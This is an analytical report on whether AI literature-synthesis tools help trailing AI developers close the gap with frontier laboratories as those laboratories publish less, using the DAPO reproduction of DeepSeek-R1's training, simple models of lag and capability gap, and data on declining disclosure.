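# AI research-synthesis tools and catch-up by trailing AI developers as frontier laboratories publish less

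## What the tools do and what catching up means

AI research-synthesis tools search the scientific literature, read what they find and write an answer or a review with citations. They can work through hundreds of papers in the time a person needs for one. The companies that build the most capable AI models, however, have been publishing less about how they train them. The question is whether these tools help trailing developers catch up, help the leading companies just as much, or matter little compared with computing power, hiring and the copying of models. A further question is whether the leading companies would put less time and effort into making their systems safe if their lead shrank.

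Suppose a leading company has shown that a certain kind of training makes a language model much better at mathematics. Its report gives the name of the algorithm, the main equations and the scores. A team of ten people at a small firm runs the algorithm as described and gets a clearly worse model, because the report leaves something out and the team does not know what it is.

Something similar happened to a much larger group in early 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, a starting model that DeepSeek had also used. Their version scored 30 points on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, while DeepSeek's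 had scored 47.

The algorithm is easy to write down. The model produces a group of answers to each question (sixteen here), a rule marks each one right or wrong, and each answer receives an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the answers with a positive advantage more likely. Problems appear at scale. When all sixteen answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, and the share of such questions grows as training goes on. Under the usual limit on each update, a token (a word or piece of a word) with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so the model soon stops producing unusual answers. Answers that run over the length limit count as wrong even when their reasoning is sound.

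The ByteDance group dropped the questions with uniform results, raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, and changed both the penalty for long answers and the way the training signal is averaged. As the group added these changes one at a time, the score rose from 30 to 36, 38, 41, 42 and finally 50. Dropping the uniform questions came last and produced the largest gain, though the size of each gain depends on the order of the changes. *DAPO* suggests that the R1 report may have left out critical details, and it cites other groups that had similar trouble.

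A ten-person team would have had far less computing power than ByteDance, but it could have used a tool to read the literature. Before March 2025, that tool might have gathered the other groups' accounts of failure, which would have been of some use, but it could not have found this set of fixes because nobody had published it. From then on, the recipe was public, along with its code and data.

### How a research-synthesis tool works

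Suppose the team asks such a tool why its training run stalls at 30 points. The tool first splits the question. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which one language model, the orchestrator, draws up a plan and issues tasks, each with a search query and a short note on what to look for in the retrieved documents. One task might look for failed attempts to reproduce R1, another for known causes of a collapse in the variety of a model's answers.

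The queries then go to an index of papers. *Medea*, an AI agent for drug discovery, for example, uses a language model to turn the user's request into search terms, then queries two scholarly databases (Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex) in parallel. It removes duplicates by comparing titles and document identifiers, and keeps the abstracts, citation counts and publication data. Many tools also search by meaning. They convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts on similar subjects lie close together, and fetch the passages nearest to the query. Some tools also follow citations from one paper to the next, which *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI across the whole research process, describes as a way to improve coverage.

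This first search has to be quick because the index may hold tens of millions of entries, and it returns many irrelevant results. A slower second pass then ranks the results. LitLLM, one of the systems covered in *AI-Assisted Tools for Scientific Review Writing*, reranks retrieved papers for relevance. *Medea* has a language model score each paper for its topic and type of study.

In the orchestrator design, reader models next extract the information the task requires from each document, and an aggregator merges the extracts into a mini-report. The orchestrator compares the mini-reports with the plan and issues new tasks where something is missing. It stops when it rates the material as sufficient or when it reaches a preset limit on computation. A writer model then drafts the final report with citations. A user who sees only that report may not know why the orchestrator stopped.

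*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces all this to three actions (search, fetch, stop) and one formula, r = f_θ(q, D), where q is the question, D is the pool of documents gathered, f_θ is the language model with its trained parameters θ, and r is the report. A good report must rest on D, reconcile the sources in D with one another, and answer q in full. If a fact is absent from D, the model can only supply it from memory, guess it or leave it out.

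The last step is to check the draft against its sources. *ScholarStack* (2026) describes a system that lets the model cite only facts already registered from papers, rejects any passage whose citations it cannot trace, and labels each cited item as supporting, opposing or limiting the statement. Tracing citations catches invented references but does not by itself catch a real paper that the model has misread. Kong and colleagues regard faithfulness to what papers say, more than fluency, as the main limit on the tools.

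A synthesis can be poor even if it summarizes each paper accurately. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a trustworthy synthesis should separate what researchers observed from what they inferred, and results that others have reproduced from results that only one laboratory has reported. It should also distinguish the tool's own conclusions from those in the papers, and it should not count several papers on the same dataset as independent evidence. The ten-person team could waste computing time if a tool blurs these distinctions, because a trick that worked once, on one model, for the people who proposed it is much less likely to justify an expensive training run than one that three groups have confirmed.

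### Finding papers, writing reports, running code

Products with similar descriptions do quite different amounts of this work. Paper-finding tools concentrate on search and ranking. Undermind's own page, *your AI co-researcher for the literature*, describes a tool that asks follow-up questions, evaluates hundreds of papers and follows citation trails "until it's found everything". But Tay, a university librarian whose library subscribes to Undermind, writes in *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?* that makers have tuned such tools to give researchers a useful working set quickly rather than exhaustive coverage. A working set may be enough for a team looking for one missing technique, as long as the set includes a paper that describes it.

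General deep-research agents handle every step from planning the research to writing a cited report, and they usually search the open web as well as papers. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell them, but there are also free versions. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) presents a free system that writes long reports on scientific questions, and its key components are open source. *QUEST* (2026) introduces a family of open deep-research models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, the smallest of which would fit on an ordinary computer. A trailing group therefore does not need a leading company's permission to use this technology.

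Agents that write and run code go further, turning the text of a paper into a working program. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for AI research assistants, separates literature tasks from code tasks. It provides agents with a searchable body of papers for literature tasks and a computational notebook for running code for code tasks. In some of the code tasks, an agent must set up and run machine-learning experiments from published papers, and in others it must carry a whole project from idea to written report. Kong and colleagues explain that turning a paper into code is harder than ordinary programming because papers mix prose, equations and pseudocode and leave key implementation choices implicit. A program can therefore run without error and still implement the wrong method.

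By trying settings until the score rose, an agent that runs code could in principle have done part of what the ByteDance group did. But that is experimentation, which takes more computing power than reading. In this report, "research-synthesis tool" means a system that finds, reads and reports on research. Evidence from agents that also run experiments concerns a broader and more expensive ability.

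### The vocabulary of catching up

A leading laboratory is a company whose models are at or near the highest capability at a given time. OpenAI was one when it released o1. *VAPO* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of training, credits that model with the shift to extended reasoning. A trailing developer is any group whose models are behind, such as a university department, a small firm, a foreign company or the ten-person team. The labels are relative. DeepSeek trailed OpenAI in reasoning models while ByteDance's researchers were trying to match DeepSeek.

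Lag and capability gap are easy to confuse. The lag is the time a trailing developer needs to match a capability that a leader has already shown. If a leader shows it in March and the follower matches it in November, the lag is eight months. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability on a given date, such as the 17 AIME points between DeepSeek's result and the ByteDance group's first run. The gap can widen while the lag stays constant. If leaders gain 12 points a year on some index, a follower six months behind is 6 points short. If the leaders' pace doubles, the same six-month lag amounts to 12 points.

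Some ways of catching up require very little reading. A team can start from an open-weight model such as R1, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and inherit its abilities without knowing how they arose. Another way is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists, for example, an open dataset of 1.4 million distilled reasoning examples. Weights and outputs do not contain the method that produced them, so other groups still had to work out how to train a model like R1 after its release.

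Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners have but papers do not record, such as an engineer's sense, gained from many failed runs, of which dips in a training curve will recover and which call for a restart. It differs from knowledge that a company could write down but withholds. The looser limit of 0.28, for example, could be stated in one line once somebody decided to publish it. A tool can pass on withheld knowledge as soon as any group publishes it, while tacit knowledge tends to move with the people who have it.

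What a group can do with published knowledge depends on its absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define in *Absorptive Capacity* as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it. A team that has trained models before will see at once why a paper on the variety of a model's answers bears on its stalled training run, a connection that newcomers may miss. Researchers have long used the idea to study organisations, and *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* counts over 10,000 publications that cited it in its first twenty years.

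Cohen and Levinthal hold that this ability is largely a function of what the firm already knows. They draw on research into individual learning, including an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. Research and development therefore produces new knowledge and also keeps the firm able to understand other people's. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can end up in what they call lockout, where it no longer notices signs that it should start again. Hiring is only a limited remedy, because new staff take time to learn the firm's unwritten routines.

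The theory is about industrial firms and predates tools that summarise papers, but two of its parts carry over rather well. One is the gatekeeper, an employee who follows technical developments outside the firm and explains them in terms colleagues can use. A research-synthesis tool does much the same job. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a capable gatekeeper is not enough, since colleagues must know enough to act on what they hear. Tay's experience suggests that prior knowledge matters even earlier. His library's users tend to be disappointed by the results of broad queries that connect fields with different vocabularies, and he concludes that finding the papers takes expert judgement.

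But in Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's own research matters less for absorbing outside knowledge when that knowledge is easy to learn, and doesn't help at all in the extreme case where anybody can assimilate it without special expertise. If the tools made frontier methods easy to learn, they would reduce one of the advantages of having been in the field for years. If they only make methods easy to find and summarise, most of that advantage remains.

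A safety margin is the time and effort a developer can spend on safety before a rival overtakes it. A laboratory nine months ahead can test a new model for three months and still release it first, but a laboratory only two months ahead would be overtaken during the same tests.

### Five claims in a row

The worry that research-synthesis tools will make AI development less safe depends on five separate claims.

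1. Knowledge that would help a trailing developer is still being published.
2. The tools recover that knowledge in a form the developer can use.
3. Trailing developers gain more from the tools than leading laboratories do.
4. Reading is a material part of the lag.
5. A shorter lag reduces safety margins.

The R1 episode is relevant to the first two. Another follower worked out the missing details and published them, so a leader's silence does not necessarily keep such details out of the open literature. *DAPO* came with code, data and exact settings, which makes a tool's task about as easy as it can be, but a tool cannot recover the decisive detail from a report that omits it.

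Judging the fourth claim requires knowing how much of the lag is spent reading, as well as how much the tools speed reading up. If reading takes up a share s of the lag, a tool makes reading k times faster, and the other work takes as long as before, the lag falls by the fraction s(1 − 1/k). If s is 10% and the lag is eight months, even instant reading saves only about 24 days. This estimate is too low if good reading spares a team some failed experiments, because s should also include the time those would have taken. It is too high if people read while their training runs are under way, as they usually do.

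The worry depends on all five claims, so the probability that it is justified cannot exceed the probability of the least likely claim, and will usually be lower. If the claims were independent and each had an 80% probability, all five would hold only about a third of the time. They are not independent, since a fall in publication weakens the first and reduces the material the second depends on, and each is a matter of degree. The example therefore only illustrates how quickly confidence falls as claims are added.

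The fifth claim does not depend on the other four. Distillation, open weights and hiring can shorten a trailing developer's lag even if no one reads a paper, and any effect of a short lead on safety would be the same in that case.

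## Three views of who gains most

Of the five claims, the two most open to disagreement are that trailing developers gain more from the tools than leading laboratories do and that reading makes up a material part of the lag. One view is that trailing developers gain most because they have the most left to learn. A second is that leading laboratories gain most because they have the strongest models, private records to search and the computing power to test what they find. A third is that very little will change because developers spend most of the lag on something other than reading.

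The people who come closest to arguing for these positions build or study AI tools for reasoning. They were mostly writing about whether such tools would speed up AI research as a whole, rather than who would gain most, so the arguments below are partly reconstructions from what they wrote.

### Newcomers have the most left to read

An engineer at a leading laboratory read the main papers on reasoning models as they came out, and may have written one of them. She has also heard from colleagues which popular tricks stop working in large training runs. The ten-person team starts without this knowledge, so it has to find the papers, read them in what may be a second or third language, and decide which ones to believe.

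Deciding which papers to believe probably takes the most work. If forty papers each report an improvement to GRPO and only five of the improvements matter, the team has to read all forty to find the five that the engineer already knows. A tool that finds the forty papers, translates them and sorts them by how many groups have confirmed each result might save the team weeks but the engineer only an afternoon.

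Ought, the non-profit laboratory that built Elicit, an early AI tool for literature reviews, planned in 2022 for the tool both to push the frontier forward for experts and to make good reasoning easier for people who lack the expertise, time or tools to manage alone. In a question-and-answer session that August, its staff listed some everyday successes, including helping people get started in new fields and showing them research they had not found on Google Scholar. These are Ought's reports on its own product, and the users it mentioned were not training language models. One was refining a dissertation proposal and another was writing a grant application for restoring a forest.

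Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an essay on the reliability of AI research help, describes the same pattern among individual users. He writes that language models are much more useful to people with less expertise in a field, and that the level of expertise below which they help keeps rising. He adds that people easily overestimate how fast it rises, because models do best on shallow tests of competence and most people can give only shallow tests outside their own field.

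Programming contests offer some evidence that people set more records when they can see the best work so far. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied record-setting in nine areas, including 19 contests in which entrants wrote programs for problems that have no known fast and exact solution. Everyone could see the leading entries throughout the earlier contests, but in later ones the organisers hid them for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records as hidden phases over the same interval. Their explanation is that an entrant who can see the leading program can change one part of it and resubmit, while one who cannot must either improve a weaker program or attempt a large leap.

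The contests may be a weak guide to how research-synthesis tools affect AI developers, although these tools also make public work easier to see. Contestants had a complete program and could try again with little effort. A paper contains much less, and a team with an excellent summary of it still has to write the code and pay for the training run. The contests are more like *DAPO*, with its released code and data, than the R1 report.

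Newcomers also have to judge whether the tool's answers are correct. Demski often asked models for mathematical proofs and received plausible arguments that assumed what they were supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the flaws in o1's. Newer models have since replaced both, so these examples matter less than the pattern he draws from them, that answers become convincing faster than they become correct. If he is right, the errors do the most harm to readers who cannot check the answers, and the teams that most need a summary would also be the most likely to waste a training run on a bad one.

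### Leaders can search their own records

The engineer at the leading laboratory has the same tool, or a better one, because a laboratory can use a new model internally before selling it. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) is an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It predicts that leading companies and governments will have "a big advantage" in developing AI tools for reasoning when companies first build AI that could automate almost all economically relevant work, because they will have access to the newest models and algorithms. The essay favours starting such projects inside the companies, partly in case outside efforts can no longer compete. However, this prediction is about a later period, and the essay is more about forecasting and strategy than about reading machine learning research.

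What the leaders have to read seems to me a stronger ground for this view than the quality of their models.

Suppose a laboratory has run 3,000 experiments in two years, most of which failed, and has kept the settings, training curves and a short note from whoever stopped each one. An engineer there who wants to loosen the limit on updates can search these records, which outsiders cannot see, to learn whether anyone has tried it, on what size of model, and why they gave up. In 2022 Ought said it might one day offer a service for research organisations to run Elicit on their own documents. A trailing developer could buy such a service too, but it would have far fewer experiments to search.

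Leaders can also test more of what they find. A search for ways to rescue a stalled training run might return thirty suggestions. With enough processors, a laboratory can try all thirty on small models within a week and keep the four that work. A team that can run only three trials has to guess which suggestions to test, so the same list is less useful to it.

*AI for AI for Epistemics* (Forethought, 2026) applies a similar argument to building the tools. As AI takes over more research and development, a larger computing budget will produce a better tool, so the best tools may come from well-funded developers. The article also expresses some concern that whoever has the best tools could use better information to gain financially or politically, and so stay ahead. However, in discussing tools that track misinformation, it describes computing power as more evenly available than editorial judgement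 and expertise. This is less reassuring in the case of AI developers, because much of the gap between leaders and followers is in computing power.

The contest data also offer this view some support. In data-science competitions where entrants could not see one another's solutions, Yin and Wang found that current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate. Everyone else's rate fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of attempts so far, a tenfold drop between the hundredth attempt and the thousandth. In the model they use to explain this, the holder's rate falls as 1/ln n, or by about a third over the same stretch. They extend the result to AI companies that keep their best work private, but only by analogy. The comparison also probably overstates the value of access alone, because record holders may be better at the task and would then set more records even if everyone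 saw the same solutions.

### Reading may take too little time to matter

In 2022 a reader asked Ought whether Elicit might speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research. Ought replied that Elicit would contribute something to capabilities, but that a large contribution would be surprising, because Ought meant to concentrate on safety-related research and other tools and organisations were pursuing capabilities directly. It added that if Elicit did prove so useful, it would also be very useful for safety research. That may be true, but it does not show whether trailing developers would catch up, since a tool can help every developer and still help some more than others.

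Ought also reported that users said Elicit saved them about one to two hours a week, or 2.5% to 5% of a 40-hour week. If a trailing developer shortened a 120-day lag by the same share, it would catch up three to six days sooner. This is a very rough guide because the users estimated the savings themselves, they worked in many fields, and Elicit was then a much simpler tool than those now available.

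Even a perfect tool might not change much. Forethought's 2024 essay suggests that fully automating highly structured literature reviews, such as finding and combining randomised trials of medical treatments, might not speed up strategic work very much. Similarly, a model-training team with a flawless summary of every paper on GRPO would still have to collect data, rent processors, fix its code and wait for the run to finish.

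Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, ask more generally whether building useful AI applications speeds up AI itself. They think peripheral applications, such as automated negotiation, can change the pace of AI only by attracting investment or drawing talented people away from other AI work, and that the net effect is likely to be very small. Automating research could have a larger effect, because progress in one area may help to automate another. A research-synthesis tool does part of AI research but runs no experiments, so it would probably affect the pace of AI more than a negotiation tool and less than an agent that trains models.

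A reader's comment on *AI for AI for Epistemics* supports the opposite view. The commenter writes that much of the hard part of a research project is working out what the problem is, what people know about it and what one can infer. If so, much of the time a team saves through better reading would come from not starting runs that would have failed.

### The 120-day lag

A small model with invented numbers makes the three positions comparable. In the model, a trailing developer needs 120 days to match a result that a leader has shown, and spends 15 of them finding and reading papers. A tool that triples the speed of this work cuts the 15 days to 5, so the lag falls by 8.3%, to 110 days. If the leader gained nothing from the tool, the capability gap would shrink by the same proportion.

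But the leader also reads. Suppose reading takes up 4% of its work. If it reads three times as fast, it does in 97.3 days what used to take 100, so its pace rises by 2.7%. The capability gap equals the leader's pace multiplied by the lag, so the new gap is (110/120) × 1.027, or 94.2% of the old one, a fall of 5.8%.

If 15% of the leader's work gains in the same way, because the tool also searches the laboratory's private records, the leader finishes 100 days of work in 90 and its pace rises by 11%. The trailing developer still reaches each result 110 days after the leader, which is ten days sooner than before anyone had the tool. But because the leader now moves faster, the gap between them on any given date is about 2% wider than it was before.

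Someone who expects little to change would dispute the 15 days. If reading takes only 3 of the 120 days, tripling its speed saves two days and cuts the lag to 118. But if reading is 4% of the leader's work, the leader speeds up too, and the gap widens by 1% overall.

| Reading in the lag | Share of leader's work that gains | New lag | Change in leader's pace | Change in capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
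| 15 days | 0% | 110 days | none | −8.3% |
| 15 days | 4% | 110 days | +2.7% | −5.8% |
| 15 days | 15% | 110 days | +11.1% | +1.9% |
| 3 days | 0% | 118 days | none | −1.7% |
| 3 days | 4% | 118 days | +2.7% | +1.0% |

The earlier formula for the lag extends to the gap. With reading again a share s of the lag and k times faster, and with w as the share of the leader's work that gains equally from the tool,

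new gap ÷ old gap = [1 − s(1 − 1/k)] ÷ [1 − w(1 − 1/k)].

The gap shrinks if s is larger than w and widens if w is larger than s. A faster tool makes the change larger but doesn't reverse it. If reading takes 15 days of a 120-day lag, s is 12.5%, so the gap widens when the tool speeds up more than 12.5% of the leader's work.

This weakens the argument that leaders will win because they have the best models first. Suppose the trailing developer keeps the tool that triples its reading speed, while the leader gets one that reads instantly. If reading is 4% of the leader's work, the leader's pace rises by only 4.2%, and the gap still shrinks by 4.5%. The gap would widen only if the instant reader took over more than 8.3% of the leader's work. The private records therefore matter more to the argument than the better model does, because they let the tool speed up more of the leader's work.

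The model is based on the assumption that faster reading has no effect on the other 105 days, which could easily be wrong in either direction. A confidently worded but mistaken summary that leads the team into a failed ten-day run cancels the whole saving. If a paper instead helps the team avoid a failed twenty-day run, the lag falls to 90 days, and with reading at 4% of the leader's work, the gap shrinks by 23%.

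### A shorter lag with the same gap

A trailing developer can reach a given capability sooner and still remain just as far behind the leader, for reasons unrelated to reading research. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines this effect through the cost of training. Training a program to classify ImageNet pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper expresses a model's performance as p = f_c(i), where i is the money spent on computing for training and f_c, called compute efficiency, combines the effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

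When f_c improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Any given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. If everyone shares the improvement, small developers reach existing capabilities while the biggest spenders reach new ones.

The lag can shrink while the gap stays the same, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose performance rises by one point whenever the product of spending and efficiency grows tenfold, and the leader always spends 100 times as much as the follower. The leader is then two points ahead. If efficiency improves tenfold every year, the follower reaches the leader's present level in two years. If it improves tenfold every six months, the follower needs only one year. The lag has halved, but the leader is still two points ahead because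 its own models have also been improving twice as fast. A tool that sped up everybody's work on algorithms equally would have the same effect.

Pilz and colleagues also describe when the leader's advantage shrinks or grows. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that task has almost nothing left to gain and others can catch up. But leaders can widen the gap by raising their spending faster than everyone else and keeping their best algorithms to themselves.

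Whether there is a ceiling can depend on the measure. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare developers whose computing budgets keep growing with developers on a fixed budget, when both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. They prove that the difference between the two groups eventually disappears on any score with an upper limit. On a score without a limit, the difference persists unless the score grows very slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

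Their example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct, a share that cannot exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with tolerable errors, and that length has no obvious limit. Over time, the first engineer will notice less and less difference between expensive and cheap models, while the second will keep noticing it.

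A single test can make the gap look smaller or unchanged, depending on how it is measured. If the leader gets 1% of the questions wrong and the follower 10%, their scores are nine points apart. If both then cut their errors tenfold, the scores are only 0.9 points apart, but the follower still makes ten times as many mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues make the same point about counting "nines" of reliability, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Anyone who reports that a tool has helped trailing developers close the gap should say which measure they used.

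The lag and the gap also matter for different things. The lag is how long a leader has a capability to itself, and Pilz and colleagues argue that society's efforts to limit harm from a dangerous capability depend on that time. The gap is closer to what a customer sees when comparing two products on the same day. The two are related. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) observes that when AI is progressing rapidly, small differences in time can mean major differences in capability.

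### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on what is public. If the leaders stop describing their methods, a trailing team will spend fewer days reading and more days experimenting, while the leaders' private records will be as full as before. Less publication therefore favours the leaders, or makes the tools matter less to everyone.

The views also differ on how much the tools recover from public material. If a tool can handle only half of the reading and the team does the rest at its old speed, the 15 days fall to 10 rather than 5, and the lag is 115 days. The team still gains, provided the tool makes no serious mistakes in its half.

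Who gains most also depends on who uses the tools. Ought wrote in 2022 that it favoured more altruistic people and organisations when deciding whom to work with and give access to, and that it monitored use to prevent misuse. A company can do this with a service it runs, but nobody can control access to open models such as QUEST, or monitor their use, once other people have downloaded them. Wide access does not guarantee equal use. If the leader builds the tool into its daily work and the trailing developer ignores it, the lag stays at 120 days and the gap grows by 2.7%.

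The largest uncertainty is probably the other 105 days. If the team spends them waiting for processors and training runs, the tool would not shorten them. Open weights might, and if they cut the other work to 45 days, the same ten-day saving would be a sixth of a 60-day lag. If many of the 105 days go on trial and error that a published result could have prevented, the tool might save far more than the 15 days of reading. To find out, one would have to check how many of a team's failed runs it would have skipped if it had known what others had already published, because the time it spends reading would not show this.

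## How much of what leading laboratories know is still published

How many failed runs a team can avoid by reading depends on what other developers have published. In 2017 the leading laboratories published a great deal. That June, eight researchers, most of them at Google, posted *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The paper gave the equations, the number of layers, the formula for adjusting the learning rate during training, and the hardware and time used to train the larger version (eight processors for three and a half days). The researchers also released their code, and a small team with eight such processors could have repeated the work.

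Drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but AI companies have learned that they often gain little from disclosure, according to Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas. He spoke to *Science* for a 2026 news story, which the blog Roughly Daily reproduced in *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told the same reporter that Google had patented parts of the Transformer, but he doubted that anybody was paying to use them.

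OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 gave test scores at length but left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset make-up and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. In February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that for about a decade, companies had attracted academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing, so their results reached universities. After ChatGPT, the top firms began asking staff to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

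The best-known change of policy was at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former researchers, reported that the laboratory was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts could be accurate, since a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still delay the few that would most help a rival.

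The evidence on what came later is thinner. Roughly Daily links to a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind has broken up the team behind AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures. The blog's author reads this as a move away from work that DeepMind used to publish, but a reorganisation is weak evidence about publication. Others have started to push for open research. Bratton (2026), in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*, reports that Andy Konwinski, who co-founded both companies, wants academics to focus on research that anyone can read.

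### What companies disclose about their models

Policies and interviews show that laboratories became more guarded, but not by how much. One way to measure the change is to check what developers release with their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) does this for a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code, and only four had training code under an open-source licence. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had no training code released.

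Part of that change reflects who builds notable models. Industry produced 87 of the 95 and universities produced one, so the proportion without code would have risen even if no company had changed its practices. Epoch also picks the models by hand, using criteria such as record performance and citations, so the list is not a complete count.

According to the index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training dataset size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, apparently because the companies with the largest models stopped reporting them. The computing power used in training is harder to hide, because Epoch can often estimate it from the hardware or from a model's test scores. A trailing developer may therefore know roughly how much computing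 power a rival used without knowing what data the rival trained on.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two figures are not fully comparable because the 2025 edition added indicators on data acquisition, model use and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

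The newcomers could explain the whole fall only in an extreme case. If the companies that remained on the list had kept an average of 58 and every newcomer had scored zero, newcomers would have had to make up 31% of the list to bring the average down to 40. The new indicators are a bigger problem because, if they cover things that companies have never disclosed, they lower the scores of companies that disclose as much as before.

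The index's total score also mixes information that would help a competitor with information that mainly helps the public. Companies disclose least about training data, training compute and what happens after release. The first two would help a trailing developer, but a report on how customers use a chatbot would not help it train a better one. Companies with open models score above the average. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, score in the middle, and the index suggests that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have no reason to seek a high one.

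### 950 papers out of 919,486

Another way to measure disclosure is to count papers. Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis did this for AI unicorns, private AI companies worth more than $1 billion, in *Negligible Participation in the Scientific Literature of AI Unicorn Startups*, a July 2026 preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. They identified 317 such companies from 1998 to 2025 and searched for articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints whose first or last author worked at one of them. Those positions usually go to the person who did most of the work and the person who directed it.

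Herald Business, a Korean newspaper, reported that 166 of the companies, more than half, had never led a paper. In 2025 the companies together led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, about one in a thousand.

This number is weak evidence about the leading laboratories. Google, Meta and Alibaba are publicly traded and therefore not unicorns, so DeepMind's embargo could not affect the count. Many of the 317 companies presumably sell applications built on other firms' models and have no frontier training methods to hide. The count also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which AI companies now use to announce much of their work, Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, told *Science*. He thinks the place of publication matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it.

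The preprint doesn't show a decline either. Its dataset holds 2,077 publications from 28 years. If the 950 papers from 2025 met the same rule for inclusion, that year accounts for 46% of all the publications these companies have led. The number of unicorns has also grown, so we can infer little from the rise about any one company's habits, but it certainly isn't evidence that unicorns as a group are publishing less.

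The figures on concentration are more useful. Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI alone received 39.4% of the citations, followed by Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company, with 26.6%. Citations build up over many years, so OpenAI's share partly reflects how much it used to publish. Only eight of its researchers had led five or more papers, in a company of about 4,500 people. If a few people at a few firms write most of the papers that others rely on, a policy change at two or three companies could remove a lot of useful material while hardly affecting the worldwide total of papers.

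The companies also have little financial reason to publish, since investors seem to judge them on other things. Ioannidis and his colleagues found a correlation of 0.017 between a company's valuation and its number of papers, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### More papers, with more of their code

Papers at leading AI conferences, by contrast, have become more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined all 56,800 papers in the main tracks of five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The number of papers per year rose tenfold, from 1,206 to 12,026. Among papers that report experiments, the proportion that both share code and use public data rose from 11% to 64%, and the proportion that do neither fell from 29% to 4%.

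Coakley and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the text of all 56,800 papers and answer questions about each, such as whether it links to code or names the hardware. They wrote the prompts with the help of 400 papers that people had already labelled. They then labelled a random sample of 160 themselves and found that the model had judged the presence of code correctly 93% of the time. They estimated that running the model on the full set would cost about $222, not counting its answers. Almost any trailing developer can afford to have a machine read a decade of conference papers at that price, so the cost of reading them matters far less than what they contain.

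The same study estimates that 64% of papers in 2024 were reproducible, compared with 28% in 2014. By reproducible it means that an independent group could follow the documentation and reach the same conclusions. Nobody reran the experiments. The estimate is

R = 0.86 × (share with code and public data) + 0.33 × (share with public data only).

An estimated 64% or so of 2024 papers could be replicated (0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27%). That year, 64% of papers shared code and data, and 27% shared only data. The success rates of 0.86 and 0.33 come from an earlier project, which replicated six of the seven papers that shared code and data and five of the 15 that shared only data.

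Twenty-two attempts are a small sample for a claim about tens of thousands of papers. The paper expresses the uncertainty with Wilson intervals, a standard method, which give a range of 49% to 97% for the true rate behind six successes in seven, and 15% to 58% for five in 15. The estimate for 2024 would be 35% if both rates were at the bottom of their ranges and 78% if both were at the top. The improvement over time is more certain than the level, since it holds as long as papers with code are easier to reproduce than papers without it.

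Code that a paper links to may also be incomplete or not work. The language model checked only whether a paper mentioned a link, so a fragment of code counted the same as a complete, working program. In an older study that Coakley and colleagues cite, Collberg and Proebsting could run the code of only 48% of 601 computer science papers that shared it.

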